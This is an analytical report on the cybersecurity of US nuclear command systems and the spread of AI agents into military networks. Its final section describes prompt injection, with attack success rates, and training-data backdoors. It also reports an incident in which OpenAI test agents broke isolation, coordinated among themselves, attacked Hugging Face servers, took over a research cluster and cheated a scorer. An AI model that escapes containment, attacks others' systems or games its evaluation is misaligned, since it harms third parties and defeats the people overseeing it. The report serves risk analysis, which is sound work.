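Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, had better evidence for their next report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), because they had test results to review. They read security assessments of selected weapons that the Department of Defense had tested between 2012 and 2017. They also interviewed officials from nine major weapons programs, chosen to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to others.

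The Defense Department's testers routinely found flaws serious enough to affect a weapon's mission. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of basic lapses such as poor password management. Program officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's judgment that the department probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without enough attention to cybersecurity.

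These results reveal little about any particular weapon. GAO did not name the systems, and Borja relies on later news reports for the claim that they included nuclear ones. The nine programs were not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of all weapons had such flaws. GAO also noted that engineers might have fixed a flaw found during development before the weapon entered service. But GAO thought the known flaws were probably a small part of the total, because the department had not tested every program and its tests did not imitate the full range of attackers.

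Another 2018 audit, by the Pentagon's inspector general, examined equipment already in use at five missile defense sites, which are not part of nuclear command but do similar work on classified networks. According to Euronews (2018), administrators at three of the five had not kept up with known flaws, including some that US Cyber Command had marked as urgent. One flaw that the military had rated critical in 1990 was still open when the auditors visited in April 2018. The public version of the report leaves out what could happen if someone exploited it. Like GAO's report, this audit suggests that neglected maintenance was as much of a problem as skilled intruders.

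### Warheads and suppliers

GAO has also audited the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US warheads. Because the agency works on the weapons themselves, these audits concern safety and custody more than how launch orders are transmitted. In 2022 GAO assessed whether the agency followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk. The agency had fully adopted four of them for its ordinary computers, including those it uses to design weapons, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. It had no strategy for managing cyber risk in the technology inside the weapons. GAO also found gaps in oversight that left the agency with "little assurance" that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information.

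When GAO returned to the subject in its 2023 report, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, the agency was still compiling an inventory of the relevant technology. Officials told the auditors that little in the current weapons was at risk because the weapons were old. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, they expected this to change with the newer designs due to join the stockpile after 2030. Their view of the current weapons was an informed opinion based on preliminary reviews and had not yet been audited.

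Suppliers are a concern for command systems too. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that three Air Force space programs had not followed some procedures for managing supply-chain risk. Borja notes that two of them contributed to nuclear warning or command. The inspector general warned that an adversary could have used these lapses to sabotage or alter critical parts, but did not report that anyone had done so. The Pentagon wrote these procedures for circuit boards and conventional software, which, unlike an AI agent, do not change their behavior in response to what they read.

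### Recent audits and what they can establish

The most relevant audits are the least public. In June 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, which considers the period after a nuclear attack. The office released only the title and a note that no redacted version was available.

The most relevant source is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), dated January 12, which opened an audit of how effectively the department has reduced cybersecurity risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. No result appears to be public yet. The announcement does not specify how many systems count as high-risk. The Congressional Research Service mentions an estimate of about 250 NC3 systems in total. The department is replacing many NC3 systems, so the auditors may be examining equipment that will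 soon be replaced.

A third audit covered Air Force facilities that support defense missions more generally. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force Defense Critical* (2026) checked progress in fixing weaknesses found in earlier assessments. MeriTalk reports that the audit examined five installations and that the public version omits the specific weaknesses.

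There is good reason for this secrecy, since a list of open flaws would help an attacker, but it limits what outsiders can conclude. An audit can show that what the auditors tested had a weakness on a certain date, or that they found none with the time and tools they had, but neither result establishes the current state of a classified system.

A clean audit is even weaker evidence of security because intrusions can stay hidden. The Defense Science Board reported in 2013 that successful intrusions, when discovered, had often gone unnoticed for a year or more. After months of looking, its task force also found no measure, in government or industry, that could directly determine or predict how secure a system was. A count of known flaws is a poor guide to the danger because, as the task force explained, a few altered bits in a critical place could disable a weapon, while millions of altered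 bits elsewhere might hardly matter.

### Independent analysts

Researchers outside government have had to work from public documents, interviews and scenarios. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, brought together a study group for its 2018 report. The group agreed in September 2016 that the cyber threat to nuclear weapons deserved concern. In June 2017 it analyzed four scenarios that it considered plausible and that would have the worst consequences. This method can identify outcomes officials should prepare for, but it cannot show how likely they are.

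Similar warnings appeared in two other works from 2018, Andrew Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* and the Chatham House paper *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, by Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis. Borja includes all three among studies that warn of accidental launch, unauthorized launch, or unintended war. Blair told VICE News that he worried most about corrupted warning data, which could lead a president to order a launch by mistake.

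Borja connects such weaknesses to the policy of launch on warning. One US network of warning satellites records about 8,000 infrared events a year, of which only about 200 are missile launches. Crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report each event to higher command. If a report reached the president as an apparent attack, launch on warning would leave only minutes to work out whether it came from missiles, a software fault or an intruder. Borja concludes that the United States should give up the policy and accept some loss of availability in exchange for safety. This would give people time to discover a flaw in the equipment before acting on a false warning, though it would not fix the flaws themselves.

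### Old isolated equipment or digital replacement

Officials have often treated the age of nuclear systems as protection. At the 2013 hearing, Kehler said that nuclear weapons and their communications were older and therefore less vulnerable to attack over a network, according to Fox News' *Official worried about cyber attacks on US nuclear command and control*. In principle, isolation helps with both requirements because it gives an outsider fewer ways to insert a false order or block a real one.

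Futter, a professor at the University of Leicester, also told VICE News that replacement might eventually leave staff operating systems they did not understand, which would make mistaken reports harder to recognize. The alarms of June 1980 support his concern, because staff rejected them partly by noticing that the raw numbers made no sense.

But old equipment wears out. By 2016 one command system that still used eight-inch floppy disks cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because nobody made the spare parts anymore. Borja also argues that age does not make a computer secure. Pentagon testers examined some decades-old systems that were widely believed to be safe and found that later updates could give an attacker a way in.

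Separating a system from the internet stops many remote attacks but does much less against insiders and suppliers. In 2008, malicious software got onto the Pentagon's classified networks, probably because an authorized user connected an infected drive, and the Pentagon then banned such drives for more than a year. In 2010, the Stuxnet program damaged machines at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection.

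The case for digital replacement rests mainly on positive control. Hays expects replacement to make systems faster, more resilient and better able to work together. He also warns of new weaknesses in cyberspace and the radio spectrum, citing Herbert Lin's book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021). Replacement lets engineers design security in from the start, which costs much less than adding it later.

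New equipment has a mixed record. In 2015, Pentagon testers found that some nuclear emergency messages sent to a new family of communication terminals never arrived or arrived corrupted, even though no attacker was involved. According to the next year's test report, failures in the system were still preventing realistic tests. New equipment can also become outdated while in service. Britain's Royal Navy installed a customized version of Windows XP on its missile submarines in about 2008, and Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for the standard product in 2014.

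Commercial parts cost less and do more, but they add to the difficulty because their makers often provide little design documentation and the parts may come from factories in several countries. They also need regular updates. Minuteman missiles are supposed to be ready at all times, so a unit that wants to take one out of service for maintenance typically asks about 45 days ahead for another missile to cover its targets. For this reason, Borja expects known flaws to go unfixed longer in weapons than in office computers.

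The same missiles show how the two requirements conflict. During maintenance, crews use physical devices that prevent a launch. If they left these in place all the time, no remote intruder could fire the missiles, but a maintenance team would have to visit each silo before the president's order to launch could work. Borja estimates this would take minutes to hours.

The evidence does not support keeping old equipment indefinitely, because it eventually fails. But replacing a part with a digital one and connecting it to a network are separate decisions. A new digital radio can remain as isolated as the one it replaces. The Defense Science Board's 2017 advice against networking by default reflects this distinction. AI agents make it harder to keep these decisions separate, because an agent can work only with digital data and becomes more useful with each additional system it can reach. A command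 that modernized its equipment but left the parts unconnected would get much of the reliability but little of the benefit from agents.

### What AI changed in 2026

Most of these assessments were made when finding a serious new flaw required scarce experts. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It offered the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much the model helped in finding flaws.

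Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that relied on automated tools and cheap AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The center saw faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks but no new kinds, and it thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The 2018 audits did not find good practice, however, and a flaw that stays open for 28 years becomes more dangerous when attackers can search for it at very little cost.

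AI also weakens an assumption in the 2013 study. The Defense Science Board believed that deterrence would remain viable only because the most capable attackers were a few states with much to lose, and because the United States could identify who had launched an attack on that scale. With strong AI models, criminals or small states could move from using known flaws to discovering new ones, the ability that defined the board's middle tiers. The top tiers are harder to reach, because secretly planting a flaw in a supplier's product takes access and time as well as skill. Deterrence also does not work on a program that attacks without orders, as some of OpenAI's agents did during a security evaluation in July 2026.

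Defenders can use the same tools on their own software, and they have the advantage of seeing its source code. They still have to repair the flaws they find before someone else finds them.

#### The cryptography findings

Nuclear orders depend on cryptography to keep them secret and to show that they are genuine. In July 2026 a Claude model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). HAWK was not in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

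On November 30 Anthropic published four more papers on the branch of cryptography that includes HAWK. This branch uses mathematical structures called lattices and is meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper presents a new quantum attack, and the others strengthen the case for some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break the current US standards. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep adopting quantum-resistant methods. On December 3 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets those standards, said it remained confident in them.

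Another set of findings concerns cryptography already in use, and the details are secret. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that these findings had led US officials to urge a faster move to newer methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings.

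None of these assurances is specifically about nuclear command. The standards institute was referring to public standards, while the National Security Agency (NSA) oversees the protection of classified systems and does not publish which methods protect launch orders. Neither the findings nor the assurances therefore show whether those orders are secure. US crews also check each order against sealed authenticators, so its security does not depend on encryption alone.

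Waiting to replace the cryptography might leave a weakness that threatened negative control. But the senders and receivers of an order have to change together, and in a quick replacement, a unit that missed the change might be unable to read a valid message.

#### An outage caused by repairs

The director of national intelligence attributed an NSA outage in November 2026 to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. It was one of several technology outages between November 11 and 17, which also affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, among others. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026).

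Nothing public suggests that this outage affected nuclear command. But it is a recent case in which a defense against capture made a system less available, at an agency with far more security expertise than most. The same could happen to any command network that must accept repairs faster than its staff can test them.

Hypothetical figures illustrate how the burden of patching grows. If each urgent patch takes a communication link out of service for two hours, 10 patches a year make the link unavailable for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.2% of the time. If AI raises the number of patches to 100 a year, the link is unavailable for 200 hours, or 2.3% of the time.

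A second link can carry orders during the repairs as long as engineers never work on both at once. If the two links run the same software, however, the one awaiting repair still has the newly discovered flaw. Repairing both together would fix the flaw sooner but leave no working link for two hours. Using different software on each link would avoid that choice, but engineers would have two sets of flaws to find and repair.

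## Observed deployment: where AI agents already work in military networks

The US Army has begun using AI agents for some of the work of defending its networks. Elsewhere in the Defense Department, agents search intelligence and prepare options for commanders. There is no public report of these agents operating inside a nuclear command system, but the deployments show how much access military commands will give an agent and what role they keep for people. Some of these networks also supply information or protection to nuclear command.

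An announcement is evidence only that officials want a system. Once the system is fielded, people have it on a working network, but judging whether it works still takes measurements, such as how many tasks it has completed and how often someone had to correct it. Very few such figures are public.

| Deployment | Level of access | Stated human role | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents built on GenAI.mil | Varies by agent, on unclassified networks | Varies by agent | Fielded, with a count of agents built but not of their work |
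| Agent Network | Reads intelligence and operational systems and advises commanders | Commanders make every targeting decision | Launched, with development and testing still to come |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Work inside the Army's part of the defense network | People check the work and retrain the agents | Fielded, by the commander's account, with no error rate |
| AI models in the Maven system, on classified networks | Analyze intelligence and advise on targets | A person makes the final decision | Used in war, with a count of targets struck but not of errors |

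### Agents that staff build themselves

GenAI.mil is a Defense Department platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models on unclassified networks. Staff reportedly used it to build more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. That figure shows rapid uptake, but it doesn't measure how many of the agents are still in use. Who built an agent and which accounts the builder holds largely determine what the agent can reach and how often someone checks it.

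A 15-minute review of each agent would have taken about 25,750 hours, or roughly 130 people working full time for those five weeks. A department of this size could manage that, but following what each agent does afterward is harder because its behavior depends on the material it reads and the tasks its users give it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official welcomed the chance for people to build their own agents, but called tracking how every agent performs a major challenge and doubted that anyone could govern them all.

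### Agent Network

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. Agent Network builds on software from Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, and Lumbra, a newer firm.

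These agents advise people and do not act on their own. The department states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But an agent that chooses which developments to report and which options to present has already narrowed the commander's decision.

The announcement is less clear about how far the work has progressed. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", but in the same statement he described a network that "we are building". The department also promised testing throughout development and fielding. The announcement is good evidence of an active program with named partners, but it does not establish how many commanders use the network or whether its options are good.

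Defense One also cites a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. An AI model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the small unit of text it processes. Sikka argues that a model will make things up when a task needs more computation than its tokens allow. The argument is weaker for an agent that can take many steps and hand exact calculations to other software. But a promise of answers within seconds limits the number of steps, so the objection is strongest under the conditions the department is building the network for.

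### Army Cyber Command

In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, nearly a dozen people under a colonel, to develop agents for cyber work. The task force started with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents trained in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before the command let them work in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

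Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it treats each agent "just like a human operator" with basic skills. People check an agent's work and retrain it before giving it the next task. Eubank did not list the agents' permissions, so it is unclear whether they can change settings or only look for problems. If they can make changes, checking their work afterward may keep an agent from repeating an error but not stop the first one from taking effect. The Army can usually undo a bad change on an ordinary network, but in nuclear command, leaders might need a communication link before anyone noticed that an agent had cut it by mistake.

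Eubank said no agent had yet strayed. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents had done. For example, 300 independent tasks without straying would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true straying rate of 1 in 100. They would also be weak evidence about how the agents would behave on different kinds of tasks.

The command plans to loosen its restrictions as the agents improve. Eubank described writing rules based on what people had learned from running networks, and then working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The services gradually give new recruits more freedom in much the same way, and the approach is reasonable where mistakes do little harm. Any description of an agent's permissions may therefore soon be out of date.

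The Army is also buying a larger set of defensive agents through Project Griffin. More than 100 companies or teams submitted proposals, and by October the Army had narrowed them to two.

### What Strategic Command has said

Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear operations, has described its plans for AI only in general terms. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making" (quoted in Shanahan). He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

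Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to replace Cotton, answered written questions for a confirmation hearing in October 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* included 11 questions about NC3. None asked about AI, and Correll did not mention it in those answers. He promised to "explore all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to keep the network available, which could include AI but does not commit him to using it. His one concrete example of AI, outside those answers, was software to help forces understand the radio environment around them, which he called "AI-ready".

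As commander, Correll has since argued that the United States needs to coordinate autonomous systems with human control, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants to protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions. He was speaking about warfare in general, including drones in Ukraine, not about nuclear orders. Strategic Command's public statements would fit either a few small experiments or a large classified program.

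#### Cybersecurity

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military technology, give the most specific report of AI in nuclear command in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which focuses on planning, intelligence, conventional operations and office work. But they add that work on nuclear uses of AI has not stopped, citing the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity.

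They do not specify whether this software is an agent or what it can do. This matters because a program that searches activity logs for signs of an intruder only needs to read them, while one that disconnects a suspicious computer acts on the network and might mistakenly block a valid order.

The Army's agents could come to be used in NC3 cybersecurity. Eubank said that Task Force Lexington was sharing its tools with other military cyber organizations, including the Defense Department's cyber defense command. According to Correll, that command provides cybersecurity for NC3, including sensing and monitoring. No public source shows that it has used the Army's tools for NC3.

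#### Maintenance

Analysts find maintenance the easiest nuclear use of AI to accept. Software might, for example, use the repair records of Minuteman missiles to predict which parts are about to fail. Early notice of a fault would help keep the force ready, because units have to arrange cover for a missile well before they take it out of service.

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long rates the risks of AI in logistics and maintenance as modest or negligible compared with current practice. Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT who used to work for the Joint Staff, thinks agents could be especially useful for predictive maintenance and for routine updates of cryptographic keys and software.

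Those jobs require very different access. An agent that predicts failures only has to read data, while one that updates keys would handle the material that protects messages. A mistake could leave a unit unable to read a valid order, and anyone who took control of the agent might gain access to the keys. Long ranks uses of AI mainly by function, which makes updating keys routine upkeep, even though the access it requires would make it one of the most sensitive jobs an agent could have.

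### Is AI already in nuclear command?

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that no nuclear state was known to intend direct use of AI in NC3. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists published an account of a roundtable with more than 60 people from government, industry and research. In summarizing their views, it described AI as "already integrated into components of NC3 and the nuclear enterprise".

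Much of this disagreement is about which systems count as part of NC3. The roundtable considered eight uses of AI, including weapons research and maintenance as well as warning and launch orders. Shanahan puts intelligence sensors and conventional weapons in a separate category of systems adjacent to NC3.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency receives more satellite images than people could examine, so it uses machine learning for much of the initial processing. Long points out that these images are the basis for much US targeting, both nuclear and conventional, so nuclear planning already depends partly on AI. Shanahan could accept all of this and still classify the agency's software as an adjacent system.

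People also mean different things by AI. Agahi describes existing warning systems as semi-automated. Analysts who count older automated software as AI will find plenty of it in NC3, but those who mean only models that learn from data may not.

Definitions can't explain the whole difference. Software that protects NC3 networks from the inside is part of NC3 under almost any definition, so Scharre and Depp's example is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Shanahan's statement. But they wrote nine months later, and Shanahan was describing what governments intended at the time.

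The roundtable's claim is weakly supported, because the summary does not name a component or cite a document. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) also describes integration as under way, but in "nuclear systems", a broader term than NC3. The best reading is that AI already contributes to work on which nuclear command relies and has probably reached some of its supporting functions. None of these statements shows that agents are used in nuclear command. Participants in the roundtable objected to analysts who "slide too quickly from support tools to fully agentic systems".

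### How conventional networks feed nuclear decisions

AI can influence a nuclear decision without running on any nuclear system. Suppose a model labels an object in a satellite image as a mobile missile launcher. An analyst repeats the label in a report on a rival's forces. An agent on another network summarizes this report with several others and concludes that launchers are leaving their bases. A planner then revises the nuclear options, and an adviser tells the president that the rival may be preparing to attack. By then, perhaps nobody in the conference knows that the warning began with a model's guess about one image.

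Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. But he notes that AI output can enter broader assessments "sometimes without explicit attribution". Whoever writes the final assessment cannot disclose AI use that an earlier writer left out, so the rule would have to apply from the first report onward.

The requirement for two independent sensors applies only to the judgment that missiles are in flight. An intelligence report that a rival is preparing to attack may have no such check, yet it affects how people interpret the next alarm. A single alarm is far more convincing if an attack already seemed likely, so a mistaken intelligence summary could make a false alarm look real without affecting the warning system.

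The connections are likely to multiply. In his written answers, Correll supported adding "non-traditional" sensors to missile warning to draw on a wider range of data. He also wanted to keep integrating nuclear and conventional forces in military plans. More data sources could well make warnings more accurate, but each also links its own software more closely to nuclear decisions.

European Command, one of Agent Network's three partners, is also responsible for the US nuclear weapons in Europe. Nothing public suggests that the agents have any role with those weapons. But a commander who relied on the agents to follow a conventional war would probably have their assessments in mind if that war threatened to become nuclear.

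### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, and it has grown into a targeting system built on Palantir's software. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Scharre and Depp describe intelligence analysis and planning for Iran as the most notable recent military use of AI. Maven as a whole is not an agent, and public accounts do not show how many steps any of its models took without a person involved.

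One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). If he did not know, a company can supply a model for use in war and be unable to find out afterward whether it contributed to a disaster, which would make it hard for the company to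 correct whatever went wrong.

The competing explanations could all be partly true. If the intelligence was out of date, the software might have processed it as designed and still presented a school as a target. A person could then have approved the strike, as the rules require, without noticing how old the information was. Human approval establishes who is responsible, but it is a weak safeguard if the approver sees only what the system presents.

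Outsiders cannot tell from the pace of the strikes how carefully people reviewed them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. To judge the reviews, outsiders would need the Pentagon to release its review times and the number of targets that reviewers rejected.

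Before the war, Long was fairly optimistic about this use of AI. In his essay he wrote that machine learning in targeting "has not produced risky results" and might help prevent errors like the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In that case, too, planners had misidentified a building. If investigators find that AI contributed to the strike on Minab, Long's assessment will need revision.

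The lesson for nuclear forces depends on the kind of planning. Staff can review a prepared nuclear plan for months, so they have time to find an outdated record. Adaptive planning, in which staff write new options during a crisis, would be closer to the conditions in Iran. Long considers AI particularly useful for that work, though he warns that a faster supply of options could cause trouble for the people choosing among them.

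### Who can withdraw a model

The war began one day after a Pentagon deadline in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted contract terms that would allow any lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those exclusions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

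The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide what the military may do. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, it has a veto that no voter or commander gave it, and the veto might apply in an emergency. In nuclear command, this would be an argument about positive control, because a valid order could fail if a company objected to how its software was helping to carry it out.

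Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. It said it left decisions about particular operations to the military. Applied to nuclear command, its argument supports negative control, because a developer that knows how its model fails might be able to prevent a dangerous use that the customer would allow. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable had similarly suggested, less than three weeks before the deadline, that AI companies should set red lines against the use of their systems in nuclear launch authority. The dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that tries to enforce such limits.

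Neither of Anthropic's exceptions was specifically about nuclear command, but nuclear command would raise the same question of who can take a model away. A company can refuse to renew a contract or stop supplying updates. Whether it can switch off a model remotely depends on where the model runs. A copy on the government's own isolated computers could keep working without the supplier's consent, though its flaws would go unfixed. The model might also refuse a request because of how the company trained it, even if nobody at the company wanted to interfere.

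The government can withdraw a model too, and in this case the president ordered it. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. Staff would have to test every agent again after changing models, because a different model can behave differently with the same instructions and tools.

A nuclear command that relied on an agent would have far less time to deal with this problem. It could keep a second company's model ready in case of a contract dispute, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It could also make sure people could do the work without any model, but they would need to practice regularly, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

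Governments have little experience with this kind of dependence in nuclear matters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, states developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, but private companies lead AI research, mostly for commercial customers.

### China and Russia

Far less is public about AI in other countries' nuclear forces. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp consider this a valuable first step. The agreement is not binding, and it covers only the final decision, so China could still use agents in warning, planning or communications without breaking it.

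Russia did not join that agreement, or a 2022 United Nations paper in which the United States, Britain and France committed to human control. It is reportedly still investing in Perimeter, its backup command system, but this is not evidence that AI has any part in it.

Long suggests that AI might appeal most to a leader who fears dying in a first strike and trusts neither a successor nor the generals. Such a leader might want a program that imitates his decisions about retaliation. The idea is plausible because Soviet leaders had similar worries when they built Perimeter, but Long does not claim that any government is pursuing it.

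Knowledge of the US deployments comes from press releases, Senate questions, conferences and specialist reporters. China and Russia offer much less of all these, which partly explains the shortage of reports about Chinese or Russian agents. That shortage is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Shanahan thinks the line between nuclear and other systems is even less distinct in some other nuclear states than in the United States, so an agent on a conventional network there might be closer to nuclear command than its operators realize.

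Secrecy creates a further danger even if no country has given an agent such access. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command, or reducing human oversight, could be destabilizing. A government that believed this about a rival might expect the rival to decide faster in a crisis, and shorten its own deliberations.

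## Tests and incidents: whether AI agents stay within their orders

Lieutenant General Eubank said that no Army agent had strayed but gave no count of tasks or errors, so the best figures on agents' conduct come from civilian tests and incidents. They concern two of the sources of capture: an outsider who redirects an agent, and an agent that exceeds its authority without being asked. None of this evidence comes from a nuclear system, and much of it comes from security tests in which developers had told the agents to break into something.

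### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its orders and the material it reads as one sequence of text. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight, but nothing guarantees that it will treat a sentence in a report only as information. The model has to infer from the text itself whether the writer had any authority, whereas a launch crew can compare an order with a sealed authenticator.

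An attacker can give an agent instructions directly, as a user would, or leave them in an email, document or web page for the agent to find. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can use the second method, called indirect prompt injection. Intelligence staff cannot avoid untrusted material, because much of their work is reading what a rival has written.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public competition that year, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, the category closest to an agent sending or changing something without authority, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates depend heavily on what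 the organizers counted and how they averaged it, since dividing all successes by all attempts gives only about 3.4%.

A later competition tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all, so a command could not assume that buying a more capable model would solve the problem. Models released since then may do better.

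A low success rate per attempt protects an agent only if the attacker gets few attempts. The following table applies the lowest and highest rates from that competition to repeated attempts, assuming that each attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
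| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Virtually certain |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better than the table shows, but one whose failures alert the defenders might get only a few tries. Isolating the agent helps because an outsider who cannot see how it responded learns little from a failed attempt.

A second agent from a different company adds little protection as a backup if attacks that work on one model also work on the other. The organizers of the 2025 competition found that attacks carried over well to models that had not taken part. The team of He and Zharmagambetov released 95 attacks on one model, Qwen, that failed against every closed model they tried. The team may well have chosen those 95 because they were safe to publish, so this result does not contradict the earlier finding.

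### Behavior planted in training

Someone who can alter a model's training data may be able to plant unwanted behavior before any customer receives the model. The behavior can stay hidden until a particular cue appears, so a buyer who tests only the finished model could easily miss it by never trying that cue. Hays's concern about supply chains therefore extends to training data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

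The largest publicly known case of agents exceeding their authority without an outside attacker happened at OpenAI in July 2026. On July 8, the company started launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software service. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents communicating this way in the thousands, but METR took its lower figure from the agents'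 own records.

The agents executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own networks, and by July 19 they had full administrative control of a research cluster.

#### The motive

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had found them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Nobody had ordered the attack, and METR found no sign of hostility toward Hugging Face. The agents were trying to complete an assigned task, which is also what a military would want its agents to do.

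Many of those tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they spent longer on a problem.

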